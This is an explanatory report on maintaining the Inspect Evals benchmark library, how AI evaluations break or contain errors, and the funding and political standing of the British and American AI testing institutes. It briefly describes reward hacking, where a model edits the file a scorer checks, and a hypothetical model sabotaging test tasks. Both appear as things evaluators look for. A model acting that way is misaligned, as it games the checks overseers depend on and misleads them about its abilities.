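The library began in May 2024 as a handful of examples showing how to use Inspect. AISI launched it as a separate project that November with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. Allaire explained in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that they did this because organisations were each keeping private versions of the same benchmarks, which duplicated work and meant that few people checked anyone else's code. AISI contracted Arcadia Impact to manage the library from January 2025.

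The library grew from more than 70 evaluations in July 2025 to more than 90 in September and more than 120 by May 2026. Some evaluations contain several tasks, which probably explains why AISI's count is above 200.

Volunteers wrote much of this code. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive organised them and describe the process in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025). One project manager led a group of five to ten engineers for five weeks. Each volunteer took a benchmark from a published paper, planned how to convert it to Inspect, and wrote the code only after the manager and another volunteer had reviewed the plan. Volunteers worked in pairs and ran each other's versions on part of the data. AISI paid for development and maintenance, and Open Philanthropy supported the work of coordinating the volunteers.

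Volunteers contribute code to the library, but its maintainers have to find the time to review it. Language models have made this imbalance worse across open-source software by making code much easier to write. In *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, Hora and Robbes (2026) looked at 1,000 popular projects and found 118 with rules on AI-written contributions. Of these, 78% allowed such contributions, but 74% required a person to be involved. Similarly, the Inspect Evals *Technical Contribution Guide* encourages the use of coding agents, provided a human reviews and tests the code before submitting it.

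The maintainers also had to check that each converted benchmark gave the same results as the original. They ran a leading model on it and investigated any score that differed from the published one by more than 5%. Differences were fairly common, because papers often leave out settings such as the exact model version or its temperature, which controls how random its answers are. Running a whole benchmark can be expensive, so volunteers often used a random sample, costing at most $100 or covering 10–20% of the data.

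A small sample makes this check much weaker than it sounds. Suppose that a paper reports a score of 70%, and a volunteer runs 100 of the questions. Even for a perfect copy, the standard error of the new score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046

or 4.6 percentage points. If the 5% limit means five percentage points, more than a quarter of perfect copies would fail the check by bad luck. Worse, about half of the copies that really score five points too low would pass. A sample of about 320 questions would cut the false alarms to one in twenty, at more than three times the cost.

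Running the same questions repeatedly also helps, but only up to a point. Abbas and colleagues use a rule from the Anthropic researcher Evan Miller to decide when to stop. It says that the number of runs, K, is large enough once

E[σ²ᵢ] / K ≪ Var(x̄)

where E[σ²ᵢ] is the average amount by which the score on a single question varies between runs, and Var(x̄) is the variation between the average scores of different questions. To estimate both, they run 100 questions ten times each. If the first figure came out at 0.05 and the second at 0.16, five runs would reduce the first to 0.01. After that, more runs would add cost and hardly any precision, and the money would be better spent on more questions.

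### How an evaluation breaks

An evaluation can pass all of these checks and still stop working a few months later, even if nobody has changed its code. It relies on other people's software, called dependencies, to load its data, run its tools and query the model. When the developers of that software change it, the evaluation can break.

Hugging Face, which hosts many of the datasets used in AI research, made a change of this kind in 2025. Some older datasets came with a small program that unpacked them. Version 4.0.0 of the company's loading software stopped running these programs, so tests that needed one could no longer load their questions. In a funding appeal that autumn, Arcadia Impact cited the new version as a change that had made evaluations stop working entirely.

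Maintainers can "pin" the dependency, which means telling users to install the old version. This works for a single test, but if one test in a library needs version 3 and another needs version 4, a user cannot normally install both in the same place. A neglected dependency can also keep a test from running on newer software for a long time. In September 2026, the library's science test SciKnowEval did not run on Python 3.13, released almost two years earlier, because it relied on a package that didn't support that version. The test still didn't run on Python 3.13 in November.

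Silent errors are more dangerous than crashes, because the test still runs and produces a plausible number. If a scorer expects the single word "pantry" and a new model tends to answer in full sentences, the scorer marks the model's correct answers wrong, and it looks worse than the old model. In hacking tests, a model can also fail because its command line is badly configured. Errors can raise scores too. In reward hacking, a model satisfies the scorer without doing the task, for example by editing the file that the scorer checks. The maintainers therefore read logs by hand, looking for tasks that no model or person could have completed and for suspiciously easy successes.

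Some failures come from the original evaluation rather than the code. Its questions may be ambiguous or its official answers wrong, and even a perfect conversion will reproduce these faults. The 5% check cannot catch them because it only tests whether the copy agrees with the original.

Users also want incompatible things from the same test, so a change made for one group can break it for another. A government institute testing an unreleased model may need to run hundreds of copies at once, in secure sandboxes and with predictable behavior. A researcher may want to swap the scorer or rewrite the prompts, which often meant editing the library's source code. People who compare results over several years need the test to stay the same, but anyone installing it today wants it to work with current software.

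In September 2025 the maintainers asked users what was going wrong. Eight staff members of government institutes replied in detail, six from AISI and two from CAISSI, the US government's AI institute, which was then called CAISI. Some users did not trust the library's versions and ran their own quality checks before relying on them, duplicating work the library was supposed to save them.

### Three months of upkeep, in pounds and hours

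Arcadia Impact's funding appeal gives an unusually detailed account of what it costs to maintain an evaluation library, but the maintainers wrote it themselves to raise money.

AISI's contract was worth £53,000 for September to November 2025. The maintainers had asked the institute to pay for the equivalent of 3.0 full-time staff, up from 1.5, but the contract covered only 1.2. They attributed the cut to the institute's own budget constraints and to value added tax (VAT), which the contract price now had to include. If a fixed price of £60,000 includes VAT at 20%, for example, only £50,000 pays for work, and the other £10,000 goes back to the government that is funding the library.

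According to the appeal, the maintainers had promised a first response to a proposed code change within three days, further responses within 24 hours, and an answer to each bug report within three days. Prominent users sometimes also made urgent requests that needed attention within about a day. From past data, the maintainers calculated that they needed at least 68 hours of engineering time to meet their targets more than 80% of the time, and they expected to have fewer than 45. The appeal doesn't say what period these hours cover, but the team expected to have less than about two-thirds of the time it needed to answer other people's messages, which left no time to look for faults before users found them.

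The team asked for $50,000 to get through the three months, which would bring its budget to £90,000 and its size to about three full-time staff. Without the money, the team wrote, it would have to either stop most code reviews and bug fixes or cut the management that coordinated the work. At £90,000 per three months, a year of upkeep would cost £360,000, or about £4,000 for each of the 90 evaluations.

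Some of these figures need caution. A budget of £53,000 for 1.2 staff is about £44,000 per person for the three months, but £90,000 for 3.0 staff is £30,000 per person. Fixed management costs might account for the gap, though the appeal doesn't explain the difference. The appeal also reports that users and contributors complained about slow responses, while the contributor testimonials it prints mostly praise the speed of the reviews, which one contributor says usually came within 24 hours. Both can be true, since people who agree to write a testimonial are likely to have had a good experience. Better evidence that the library was useful comes from a member of AISI's staff, who wrote that the US institute had based its version of the hacking test Cybench on the one in Inspect Evals.

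The $50,000 came through Manifund, a website where selected individuals can direct other people's philanthropic money to projects they like. Hobbhahn, whose company builds its tests on Inspect, put in $10,000. He thought a large funder should support the library with "hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars". Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, covered the last $20,000 and agreed that a larger funder should take over. He added that evaluations were not his field.

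For one autumn, a library that two governments used in their own testing depended on donations from a few individuals. The sum was small by the standards of AI companies, and the donors decided quickly, which a ministry might not have done. But each gift was a one-off, and the library would need the same amount again three months later. The donors also had to judge the request largely on what the people making it told them.

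### From a library to a register

By 2026 the maintainers had concluded that they could not keep more than 120 evaluations compatible with each other in a single package, a problem that more money would not have solved. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* announced that from 8 May 2026 the library would accept no new evaluations as code. Authors now keep each new evaluation in their own online repository and submit a short file that tells users where to find it. The maintainers continue to look after the evaluations already in the library.

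The announcement cites the history of Helm, a tool for installing software on computer clusters. Helm's developers also kept all the community's installation packages, called charts, in one place until the collection became too large to manage. They then moved to a central index of charts that their authors maintain elsewhere.

Each entry in the register points to one exact version of the author's code. A user downloads that version and installs it and its dependencies separately from other tests. Updating one test can therefore no longer break another. If the author improves a test, the register keeps pointing to the old version until somebody submits an update, so scores from March and June can come from the same code.

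| | In the library, before 8 May 2026 | In the register |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the code | One shared package | The author's own repository |
| Check before acceptance | Maintainers' review and automated tests | Automated checks, with an AI model reviewing the code |
| Agreement with published results | Within 5%, or investigated | Not among the checks |
| Standards for validity and scoring | Mandatory | Advisory |
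| Repairs | Maintainers and volunteers | The author |

The remaining checks deal mainly with form and security. According to the Inspect Evals user guide, a program confirms that the entry is complete, that the code exists at the stated address and that the same test isn't already registered. For new entries and significant changes, Anthropic's model Claude then reads the code. It looks for malicious behaviour, such as stealing passwords or mining cryptocurrency, and checks that the description matches what the code does and that each task has a dataset and a scorer. None of these checks shows that the scorer marks correct answers as correct. Maintainers can overrule Claude's objections but not the program's.

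The maintainers plan to publish how well each test meets their old standards, so that users can decide how much quality matters to them. This will help experienced evaluators who have time to assess the tests more than officials who need a result quickly, because a poorly rated test still needs fixing.

The larger drawback of the change will appear later. In its appeal, Arcadia Impact had presented the library as an alternative to running "unmaintained research code from individual repos". The register sends users back to individual repositories, though with an index and a fixed version. Pinning the version stops an evaluation from changing unexpectedly, but eventually a website will move or a model provider will alter its interface, and somebody will have to update the code. A doctoral student who wrote a test for a paper may have left the university by then. The register saves the maintainers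 money by leaving this work to people who aren't paid to do it. With the staff they had, though, the alternative may have been a larger library in which more and more tests stopped working unnoticed.

The maintainers have since restricted who can change the library itself. In late May 2026 they still welcomed bug fixes from anyone. By 25 September, according to the page for the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026), they accepted code changes only from contributors they had approved in advance. Other users can report a problem and upload logs that demonstrate it, and the maintainers decide what to do. The page gives no reason for the new rule. A user without approval who knows how to fix a scoring error now has to persuade someone else to make the correction.

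Work on the library has continued. Between the September release and the 23 November release described in the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the version number rose by eight, and almost all the tests became usable on Python 3.14, which the September release did not support. The package lists AISI as its author and Generality Labs as its maintainer, and its code is still in the UK government's GitHub account. Generality Labs therefore appears to make the everyday decisions, but whoever controls the account could in principle replace it. Neither the package page nor the announcement of the register identifies who funds Generality Labs to do this. The last arrangement with published figures ended in November 2025.

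### Errors in the benchmarks themselves

The library's maintainers convert other people's benchmarks, and they can't guarantee that the originals were any good. In SWE-bench, which Inspect Evals has included since its launch, a model is given a real bug report from an open-source project and has to repair the code. Automated tests that the model can't see then check the repair. These tests can fail a correct repair, for example if they require a new function to have a name that the bug report doesn't include.

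OpenAI tried to remove such problems in August 2024 by having software developers screen the questions. The resulting set of 500 problems, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure of coding ability. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of its own selection, which The Decoder covered in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Of the 138 problems OpenAI examined because models often failed them, at least 59.4% (about 82 problems, or one in six of the whole set) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

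The audit was valuable, and OpenAI has the staff and computing time for such work. But it covered only problems that models tended to fail, and tests that are too lenient would mostly be among the problems that models passed. A developer has much more interest in finding errors that lower its models' scores than errors that raise them. This is a reason for somebody without a competing model to audit the other 362 problems.

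The audit also came late, since Arcadia Impact's appeal had already mentioned problems with SWE-bench's data in the autumn of 2025. Three months earlier, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had named SWE-bench among the recipients of its open-source grants. Radovanovic and Bornstein (2025), in *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation*, called such projects essential for measuring progress. Yet the audit's main result was a recommendation to stop using the benchmark, not a corrected version. In *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

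Epoch AI repaired its own benchmark, FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems created with funding from OpenAI. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), published in June, introduced a corrected edition that addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. The hardest level, Tier 4, had 50 problems when Epoch launched it in July 2025 and has 43 in the new edition. Users of the old scores could not easily have found these errors, because only a few people have access to most of the problems.

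Errors in the official answers to hard problems also tend to go unnoticed. While every model fails a problem, a wrong official answer doesn't affect the scores, so nobody has much reason to check it. Once models can solve the problem, their correct answers are marked wrong. The errors therefore start to matter most when people are using the benchmark to compare the best models, and a maintenance budget that runs out a year after release would end too early to fix them.

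An error in a popular library spreads further than one in a private copy. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection could become a single point of failure or encourage everyone to measure the same things. But a correction to a shared library reaches all its users at their next update, while private copies have to be corrected one by one. Sharing therefore makes it more worthwhile to pay for checking.

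Grant-makers can still find it easier to pay for something new. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), from the philanthropic organisation Founders Pledge, describes three grants for independent evaluation, worth $763,000 altogether. Two of them, to FAR.AI and Apart Research, pay for evaluations of how models manipulate people. The third gives $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition, hosted by Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. The coalition has designed a common format for recording evaluation results, which CAISSI has adopted, and the money will pay for a public dashboard for comparing them. EleutherAI also maintains an open-source evaluation harness, a community counterpart to Inspect that many researchers use to test language models, but this grant is for the dashboard.

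## How dependable are governments as providers?

Donors kept Inspect Evals going in autumn 2025 to make up for a government's budget decision, but AISI itself continued to test models. Its American counterpart, CAISSI, has faced more disruption. It has had three names since 2023 and lost two directors between April and July 2026. In June 2026, the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of AI models.

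### Two institutes without a law behind them

Neither institute can compel a company to do anything. The executive branch created the American one, CAISI, on its own authority, and it belongs to NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that CAISI lacks formal authorisation from Congress. Britain's AISI has no act of Parliament of its own either. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in a newsletter on AI policy, adds that AISI lacks direct regulatory powers and that no federal agency or leading AI company has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a grant-maker that has long supported AI safety work, so the newsletter is well informed but not neutral about how much governments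 should spend.

Britain's AISI has a much larger budget than the American centre, CAISSI. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Congress provided up to $10 million for CAISSI in fiscal 2026. Transformer puts its funding that year at about $15 million, because the centre also received half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from 8 November 2026, describes the $10 million as about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget, while Transformer gives AISI almost six times CAISSI's funding. The ratios differ because they start from different American figures, and both imply a British budget of roughly $80–90 million. AISI has more than three times the staff, but it still has more money per employee to spend on computing time and on contractors such as the managers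 of Inspect Evals.

Both institutes test unreleased models with the developers' consent. In 2026 the American centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The agreements built on earlier partnerships, which the two sides had renegotiated to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives. Transformer reports that in May the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the new agreements without explanation.

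AISI's findings are more visible than CAISSI's. Transformer reviewed the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, and found several vulnerabilities credited to AISI and none to CAISSI. This suggests that AISI found more, but the developers choose what to include in those documents, so CAISSI may have found problems that they left out.

The institutes also share different things. AISI has released software that other testers run, most importantly Inspect. CAISI and its parent agency, NIST, mostly release documents. NIST's news list includes guidance on the statistics of language-model evaluations, a review of how organisations monitor AI systems after release, and an agreement to support evaluation when federal agencies buy AI. When the Americans adapted Cybench from Inspect Evals, they used work that AISI had paid for, at no charge.

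| | AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | None | None, with bills pending |
| Funding in 2026 | About $80–90 million, as press comparisons imply | $10 million, or $15 million with the loan |
| Staff | More than three times CAISSI's | A small office |
| Access to unreleased models | By agreement | By agreement |
| Findings open to the public | Vulnerabilities credited in developers' documents | Guidance, and reports on Chinese models |
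| Shared tools | Inspect and Inspect Evals | Mainly written guidelines |

Political support is a more likely reason than legal status for the British institute's greater success, since neither institute has a statute or regulatory powers. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency, became AISI's interim director. According to Transformer, AISI has more influence across government than CAISSI, including a partnership with the National Cyber Security Centre. A future prime minister could end all of this as easily as the White House changed CAISSI.

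### What happened to the American institute

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Leading developers agreed to share details of their models with it voluntarily. The institute ran pre-release tests with AISI and drafted guidelines for public comment.

The institute survived the change of president in 2025, but in June of that year Howard Lutnick, the new Commerce Secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. His department complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", in a statement reproduced in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. By March 2026 the centre described its work in a presentation (NIST, 2026) under five headings, none of which included the word "safety": the spread of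 AI through the American economy, conditions abroad for the adoption of American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and the protection of American AI from adversaries.

As of November 2026, NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still gives the centre the lead on unclassified evaluations of national-security risks such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. It also gives the centre the job of representing American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. These duties conflict because if the centre finds that an American model is dangerous, it gives foreign regulators a reason to restrict that model, and it is then supposed to argue against the restriction.

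The centre's leadership troubles began in April 2026, when the White House removed its chosen head, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns was a respected former Anthropic researcher, and Transformer reported that the administration's hostility to Anthropic was part of the reason. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 21 July 2026). Arvind Raman was named as the next to take over (Mullick, *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump's AI safety chief*, 2026). In November the centre still had no permanent director, according to Associated Press, and the head of NIST was doing the job as well as his own.

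The centre's most important case so far came during Fall's few months there, and the centre hardly affected the result. The administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and that Fall received a briefing on the model's abilities. But the decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Transformer relies partly on unnamed sources and other outlets' reporting, so each person's influence is uncertain. Still, its account fits the centre's position as a small unit inside an agency inside a department.

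Transformer dates the halt in published assessments to June. Associated Press reports that members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and that by then OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Such a request from a developer is some evidence that the industry finds the centre's work useful, or at least prefers it to the alternatives.

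Some of the centre's work continued. NIST's page for the centre lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, so the assessment appeared in the second half of June at the earliest. In mid-November, NIST's news list also included new guidance from the centre on preparing for incidents while training and testing "super intelligence". President Trump began using that term for AI only in September, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The term is also part of the centre's third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

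The model assessments NIST lists from the centre's period as CAISI concern Chinese systems, from DeepSeek and Z.ai. Officials may have kept releasing reports about foreign competitors while holding back those about American companies. The GLM-5.2 report may equally have come out just before the halt. Either way, outsiders who want a government's view of a new American model now have to look for British findings in the developer's own publications. A nonprofit watchdog has sued for information about what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for the most advanced models, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

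### Reporting to the White House

In its November article, the Associated Press also said that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who knew about the discussions and spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The reporting line may therefore exist but not yet be settled.

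Critics told Associated Press that the arrangement could politicise decisions about hacking and biological weapons, and that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, sees it as part of a wider shift. The president has put his intelligence director, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force alongside the Pentagon's chief technology officer and two others. Toh argues that this treats model safety as a national-security matter for the executive to decide in secret, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

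Others see an opportunity for a neglected office, since a centre closer to the president might gain prominence and perhaps money. The Mythos episode gives this view some support. The centre had the technical knowledge, but the people with influence worked elsewhere, and a direct line to the White House might have brought its test results to them. AISI has benefited from similar closeness through Leung's second job.

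The American record so far supports the critics. According to Transformer, the White House removed Burns and the administration stopped the reports, so CAISI has already been affected by political attention without getting a larger budget. Closeness seems to have worked for AISI because its findings still reach the public, which makes inconvenient ones harder to suppress. The optimists will have a better case if CAISI resumes publishing assessments of American models and its appropriation rises in 2027.

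### What a statute would change

Congress funds a programme in two steps. An authorisation law establishes the programme and sets how much Congress may provide for it. A separate appropriation law, normally passed every year, makes the money available. The centre currently has an appropriation but no authorising law. The bills before Congress would provide one, and would authorise much more money than Congress has appropriated so far.

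The bill that has moved furthest is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on 18 June 2026. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later. It would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032 and give the centre a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient". Roll Call reports that he proposed $100 million a year but withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre needed. Transformer reports that House rules also kept the bill under a $20 million ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee.

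The $100 million figure comes from the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June. It would authorise that amount for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2029, ten times the present appropriation and slightly more than AISI appears to have. But the centre would receive only what Congress then appropriated, which could again be $10 million. Even if Congress appropriated the full amount in the smaller bill, the centre would have only a third more than it had in 2026 with its loan.

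A statute would secure the centre's existence more than its income. The centre's duties, such as negotiating access to models and coordinating other agencies' work on AI risks, are not currently written into law. If they were, a Commerce Secretary could not simply abolish the office or drop the duties, and applicants might be more willing to work there. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that under the committee's bill the centre could do what it does now "maybe a little bit better".

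A law of this kind would have prevented few of the events of 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft act takes its text on the centre from an older bill, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), under which the Commerce Secretary would appoint the director. The president can dismiss the secretary, so the White House could still force a director out. A law would have prevented the halt in assessments only if it had required them to be published by a deadline, with narrow exceptions for secrets. Developers' cooperation would remain voluntary unless Congress required it.

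The draft would also move the centre out of NIST, while keeping it in the Commerce Department, and have it license private auditors. Large developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The draft would let the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, give grants to the maintainers of widely used open-source software for patches, upkeep and security audits. Inspect Evals lacked this kind of funding in 2025, but as a library for AI testers it may not count as widely used.

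None of this had become law by the start of December 2026. The sponsors had split the draft into 11 bills so that each could go to the right committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none had reached the House floor, and that Obernolte thought the pieces could be combined for a vote in December. In late November, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), House Republicans still hoped to pass their legislation before the new Congress met on 3 January 2027. Bills that miss that date lapse and have to be reintroduced.

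The new Congress will have Democratic majorities in both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* on 1 December that Trahan was rewriting the part of the package on the most advanced models and might proceed without Obernolte. The dispute is mainly about how far federal law should override state AI laws. The centre is not the obstacle, but its statute has been tied to that dispute since June. A stand-alone bill with a unanimous committee vote behind it might pass more easily, but sponsors would then lose a popular provision that could help them pass the contested parts.

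### Could Congress make the testers independent?

Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hopes for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in institutions like CAISSI. The United States traditionally protected such people through independent commissions, whose members the president could dismiss only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Supreme Court Decision Weakens Independence of Federal Agencies* (2026) objects that *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, weakened that protection by giving presidents broad authority to remove the leaders of previously independent agencies.

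The US Supreme Court held that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal, because the commission exercises executive power, according to The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Expands Presidential Control Over Independent Agencies* (2026). The majority pointed to three of the commission's functions: making rules with the force of law, investigating and judging cases itself, and suing on behalf of the United States. The ruling ended a 1935 precedent. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court treated the Federal Reserve as a historical exception whose governors may keep their protection. The Korea Times' *AI has no future without credible regulation* (2026) observes that an AI agency has no comparable history.

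The ruling did not make CAISSI any less independent, however, because the centre has always been part of a department that the president controls. Burns lost his job more than two months before the decision. But the ruling made one remedy, an independent commission, much harder to achieve. A commission that licensed AI models or fined developers would perform the functions that the Court described, so the president could probably dismiss its members at will. This matters in the new Congress because Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, has proposed an independent AI safety agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

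A body that only measured things would have a better argument, since it would neither make rules nor bring cases. The Court left some room for bodies that investigate or gather information for Congress, though The National Law Review describes that room as narrow. An evaluation office might therefore be safer working for Congress, as the Government Accountability Office does, than staying in the Commerce Department. But it would be further from the intelligence agencies, whose knowledge it needs for weapons tests, and it might find it harder to get models from developers, who have signed their agreements with the executive branch.

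In Transformer's *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, the chief executive of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private verifiers of AI, proposes a different separation. CAISSI would run and validate evaluations, set measurement standards and publish its findings, while others would make the decisions with legal force. Accredited private testers would compete with one another and report to CAISSI, and the best would keep their work "no matter who holds the White House". A president could not silence a dozen private testers by dismissing one director. But if the centre accredits the testers, a hostile administration could use it to favour compliant ones. Licensing private firms also looks more like executive power than measuring does, so if Congress gives the centre more authority over testers, it weakens the argument for protecting the centre's director from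 dismissal.

Job protection for ordinary staff may matter more than protection for the director. In February 2026 the federal personnel office completed a policy that lets the administration reclassify about 50,000 career civil servants in jobs that influence policy and remove their protection from dismissal. Opponents are challenging it in court. The Korea Times opinion piece warns that a technical employee who found a favoured company's model unsafe could then be dismissed for saying so. It is unclear whether the policy covers the centre's engineers, but the threat alone could make evaluators more careful about what they write down.

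### Institutes working together

A network of government institutes might offer some protection if one of them stops speaking out. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name, as have the British and American institutes.

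The network's three joint exercises produced Kenya's new tasks and some findings about automated grading, and the network then published a document on automated evaluations in 2026. These are modest results for ten governments. The network has not produced a library that members jointly maintain. If a richer member left, one with little computing power would struggle to continue the work.

The American and British institutes have cooperated more deeply. In 2024 they tested models together before release, and NIST's news page lists another joint exercise under their newer names. Their cooperation has therefore outlasted a change of government in Washington. Governments may find joint measurement easier to defend at home than other kinds of cooperation, because comparing test methods doesn't commit them to a rule.

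The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has a stronger legal position under the AI Act of 2024. Article 92 allows it to evaluate general-purpose models, appoint outside experts to do so, and request access to a model through a programming interface or to its source code. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act set August 2026 as the start of these penalties. Repealing the office's powers would take new legislation by the Parliament and the member states, which is much harder than removing a director in Washington. The office still has to find engineers who can use these powers, and the act requires it to check developers' compliance but not to build tests for everyone else.

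### What only a state has done

Only governments have stopped a company from supplying a model. The Commerce Department did so with Mythos and Fable, and no nonprofit or industry body could have. The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan is rewriting, would give the Commerce Secretary explicit power to issue such emergency orders, according to Crowell & Moring. Governments also have to run the tests that need classified knowledge, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, uses this to argue for compulsory government reviews. He said in November that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, MeriTalk reports.

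The American AI Security Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate each model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline. That provision would protect companies from bureaucratic delay, but an understaffed agency would let models through by default, so the law's effectiveness would depend on continued funding for reviews.

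Ordinary testing before release does not depend on governments, because nonprofits do it too. Both rely on voluntary access, which developers can restrict or end. Anyone with the people and computing time can assess an open-weight Chinese model without permission. Governments have contributed money and standing to this work, and Britain has also contributed the most widely shared software for it.

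Most of the activities that lapsed in Washington were public ones. The centre kept testing models, according to two people Transformer consulted, and its agreements with developers remained in place. But outsiders lost access to its assessments of American models and the department's description of the agreements. Public access is nearly the whole value of a shared resource, because test results that only officials can read don't help hospitals, universities or foreign governments. Software depends less on continued government support. If a future British government closed AISI, anyone could still copy and run Inspect, but somebody else would have to pay to maintain it.

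## Can developers pay for shared evaluation without controlling it?

AI companies could easily afford the public work that CAISSI and Inspect Evals have struggled to pay for. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Each would spend an average of at least $200 million a year, more than twice AISI's budget. Developers also have the models and many of the people who know how to test them.

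A developer that pays for a test of its own model can influence the result in several ways. It can pick an evaluator it expects to be lenient, withhold evidence, delay the report or decline to invite the evaluator back. The evaluator may favor the developer even if the developer does none of these things. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model sabotaged two tasks out of a hundred, and the developer's engineers blame a fault in the test. If the evaluator's contract is up for renewal, it has a reason to give the engineers the benefit of the doubt.

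Outside money solves only part of the problem. A foundation can pay evaluators' salaries, but evaluators also need access to unreleased models, and the developer decides whether to grant it unless a law requires it.

### Pooling the money

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, has a fund of more than $10 million for outside research, including standardised third-party evaluations. The forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as funders, alongside philanthropists such as the Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences. Because rivals pay into the same fund, a researcher who embarrasses one company doesn't depend on that company alone for the next grant. But company and independent money are hard to separate completely. Jaan Tallinn, one of the philanthropists, was also an early investor in Anthropic.

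The Meridian Institute, a different body from Meridian Labs, at first administered the fund independently of the companies, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. In June 2025 the institute announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over management of the fund. The Forum has since announced a second group of projects, chosen from over 100 proposals, in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Nothing suggests that the Forum has favoured its members, but the fund's independence depended on a single administrator, and when that administrator closed, control passed to an association of the companies that pay for it.

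The fund is about 1% of what Anthropic alone expects to invest in safety over five years. After two rounds of grants, the Forum refers to the fund's "remaining" money, which suggests that the companies have not promised regular contributions. If they contribute no more, the grants will stop once that money is spent.

MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium of technology companies and universities, collects dues from its members and produces benchmarks itself. Its AILuminate benchmark, launched in December 2024, sends a chatbot thousands of prompts about twelve kinds of hazard, such as violent crime, self-harm and weapons. Other AI models classify the answers as safe or unsafe. A working group from companies, universities and civil society sets the standard. MLCommons released 12,000 prompts for practice and keeps another 12,000 hidden for official tests.

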